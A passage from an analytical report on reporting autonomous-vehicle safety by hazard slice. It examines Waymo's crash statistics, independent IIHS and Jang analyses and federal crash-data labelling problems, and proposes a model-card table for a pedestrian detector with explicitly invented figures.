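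Waymo raises the human crash rate to include the roughly 32% of injury crashes that American drivers don't report to the police. This correction is reasonable, but it matters most in the slice where Waymo's advantage is smallest. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. If the correction applies equally to every crash type, removing it would lower the reduction in front-to-rear crashes from 48% to about 23%.

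### How much evidence is behind a 100% reduction

Waymo also breaks its results down by city. It reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer there. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

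The confidence intervals in Waymo's charts let a reader tell the two results apart, but a coverage statement would make the difference easier to notice. For Atlanta, Waymo could state that the mileage is still too low to show whether its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers.

The overall serious-injury count depends on a few records too. Waymo uses police reports to confirm how severe the injuries were, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With only three confirmed crashes, one more would increase the rate by a third. A safety report should therefore give the number of unknown cases beside the rate.

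Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it doesn't report them separately. It also leaves out freeways, where its mileage is limited. Both decisions are sensible given the data, and Waymo explains them on the same page as the results. But the explanations are in a long list of questions and answers, and a row in the table marked "freeways: not enough evidence" would have been easier to notice.

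The pedestrian figures show the limits of waiting for outcomes. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where 93 were expected, which is a very good result overall, but the table does not separate children from adults or dark roads from lit ones. Suppose 5% of the expected crashes, between four and five, involved children stepping out from behind parked cars. Even if Waymo had had no such crashes, the 95% upper bound would be three, which would support a reduction of only about a third. Staged tests can provide evidence about such a slice much sooner, without waiting for injuries.

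### Crash rates after midnight

Waymo's researchers have come closest to a separate result for night driving in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study of crashes by time of day. The main obstacle was that official mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore estimated human mileage by time of day from commercial traffic data. They used 127 million Waymo miles.

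Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends, depending on the place and the type of outcome. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers at all the times examined. For serious injuries, the difference was significant between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m., but at some other times it was not.

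This study also quantifies the problem with using human driving as a benchmark. A car that crashed 80% less often than humans at every hour would still crash two to six times as often after midnight as it did on average. A safety report should therefore give the car's own crash rate at night as well as its percentage improvement over human drivers.

Time of day only approximates darkness, however, because a brightly lit street at 1 a.m. counts as night and an unlit road at 6 p.m. in December does not. The results also combine every kind of crash, so readers can't tell from them whether a detector misses pedestrians in the dark.

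### Independent checks on driverless crashes

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles up to 2024. The analysis found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

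Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both results can be right, because they cover different years and Waymo's excludes crashes that only damaged property. But a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the city, so results published for a slice need to specify the severity of the crashes as well as the place.

IIHS could not calculate rates for any other company. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver. In the period IIHS studied, Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count and Zoox had ten, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether those numbers are high or low for the distance driven.

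Because mileage data is missing, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share. This approach covers every operator, but a company with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

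Jang's results also help explain Waymo's front-to-rear crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio was one to one. Most of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes therefore probably involve another vehicle hitting a driverless car from behind. The driverless car may still have contributed, since abrupt braking makes a car more likely to be hit. Driverless cars were no more likely than others to be standing still when hit from behind, but a car can brake too hard without stopping. Waymo's table would be more useful if it separated crashes in which its cars struck another vehicle from those in which they were struck.

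### Labels that depend on the company

Jang also found that companies fill in some fields of the federal crash data differently. When a car drives itself, Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who tried to select driverless crashes by filtering for "None" would get 455 from Waymo and one from all the other companies combined.

Severity has a similar problem. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle had to be towed, but fleet operators also tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is light. In the federal data, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, backing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only tows of the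 other vehicle counted, no serious backing crashes remained.

Empty cars distort the comparison too. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes in one comparison and 65.6% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. This is good reason to think that empty cars don't explain most of Waymo's advantage, and to report more than one measure of severity.

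Jang used a language model to sort crashes into types from the companies' written descriptions. Its results matched the official data in 74.4% of the cases that could be checked. It identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the contact points showed that it was. Jang suspects that the model followed the operators' accounts, so Jang used the contact points instead. Anyone who sorts safety incidents with a language model should make the same check, because the text often comes from the company with the most to lose.

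### Can a public table be too reassuring?

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This is a fair criticism of Waymo's page, which opens with how many fewer crashes the company has had, but it applies less to the tables further down, which include the much weaker result for front-to-rear crashes.

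Other critics say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and lack automatic braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The study was still under peer review when Waymo cited it, but if the result holds, the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

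Waymo says that its crash figures are not meant to show whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that earlier, using its safety case. Most of the published figures also combine all the miles driven so far, so a new software version that did worse in one condition could take a long time to affect them. Developers therefore need to report test results before release as well as crash rates afterwards.

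### A report format for hazard slices

The model card has fields for factors, metrics and results by group, so a safety report could keep that structure and add the missing fields. It could take the coverage statement from RISC, and the severity classes, counts and link to exposure from Waymo's tables. The minimum standard and the list of untested combinations have to come from the developer's hazard analysis.

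The entries for the pedestrian detector might look like this. The sample sizes and failures are invented, as are the exposures and injury risks from the earlier example. The standard allows one serious injury in 5,000 dangerous encounters. For adults by day, it assumes that 4% of misses in such encounters cause a serious injury.

| Field | Adults by day | Adults at night | Children stepping out from behind parked cars |
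|---|---|---|---|
| Slice definition | Street above 1,000 lux, adult fully visible | Street below 10 lux, adult fully visible | Vehicle hides 30% to 80% of the child at the last moment when braking would help |
| Hazard | Car fails to brake for someone crossing | Car brakes too late or not at all | Car has almost no time to brake |
| Severity class | Potentially fatal; 4% of misses cause serious injury | Potentially fatal; 20% | Potentially fatal; 80% |
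| Exposure | 95% of pedestrians met | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Sample size | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50 staged scenes |
| Failures | 20 (0.2%) | 40 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.32% | 2.8% | 35% |
| Minimum standard | 0.5% or lower | 0.1% or lower | 0.025% or lower |
| Result | Meets the standard | Fails | Fails |
| Coverage statement | Enough cases to show a pass (needs about 820 without a miss) | Too few to show a pass (needs about 4,100) | Far too few to show a pass (needs about 16,400) |
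| Untested combinations | Fog; low sun with a large object | Reflective strips; crouching in rain | Night; rain; running |

The three upper bounds include the Bonferroni correction, which also raises the number of cases each slice needs. The slice for children needs about 16,400 cases, instead of the 12,000 it would need if it were the only slice tested.

In the bottom half of the table, the detector fails for adults at night. Even if the next version missed none of the 2,000 people in that slice, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.2%, still twice the limit. The developer would have to report that the slice remains unproven and collect more cases. For children, 50 scenes are enough to reveal a serious problem, but even 50 successes would leave an upper bound of almost 8%.

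The coverage statement should also describe how varied the cases are, for example by giving the number of streets, child sizes, outfits and vehicles in the staged scenes. If software assigned the slice labels, the report should name it and give its error rate. That software should never be the detector under test.

Estimates that use data from other slices, such as shrinkage estimates, should go in a separate column if they are included at all. Readers should be able to reproduce the upper bound from the two counts above it. The "details" section of the model card can list the software version and the driving speed that the standard assumes.

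A developer could bury a dangerous untested combination among pages of harmless ones. The list should therefore contain the combinations that the hazard analysis identified, in order of severity, with the reason each is untested. An entry such as "Children at night: no staged scenes yet" lets a regulator ask when the tests will happen. Hüger's crosswalk slice would belong in this list because the test left it out for lack of a suitable signal.

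After release, the developer can add crash counts and mileage for each slice, as Waymo does by crash type. These figures would also test the earlier estimates. If the exposures and injury risks in the table predicted two serious injuries to adults at night over a given distance, but ten occurred, at least one of the estimates would probably be wrong, or the cars would be meeting an unlisted hazard. The federal crash reports could supply the injury counts, but operators would have to record how many miles they drive in the dark and how often pedestrians step into the road.
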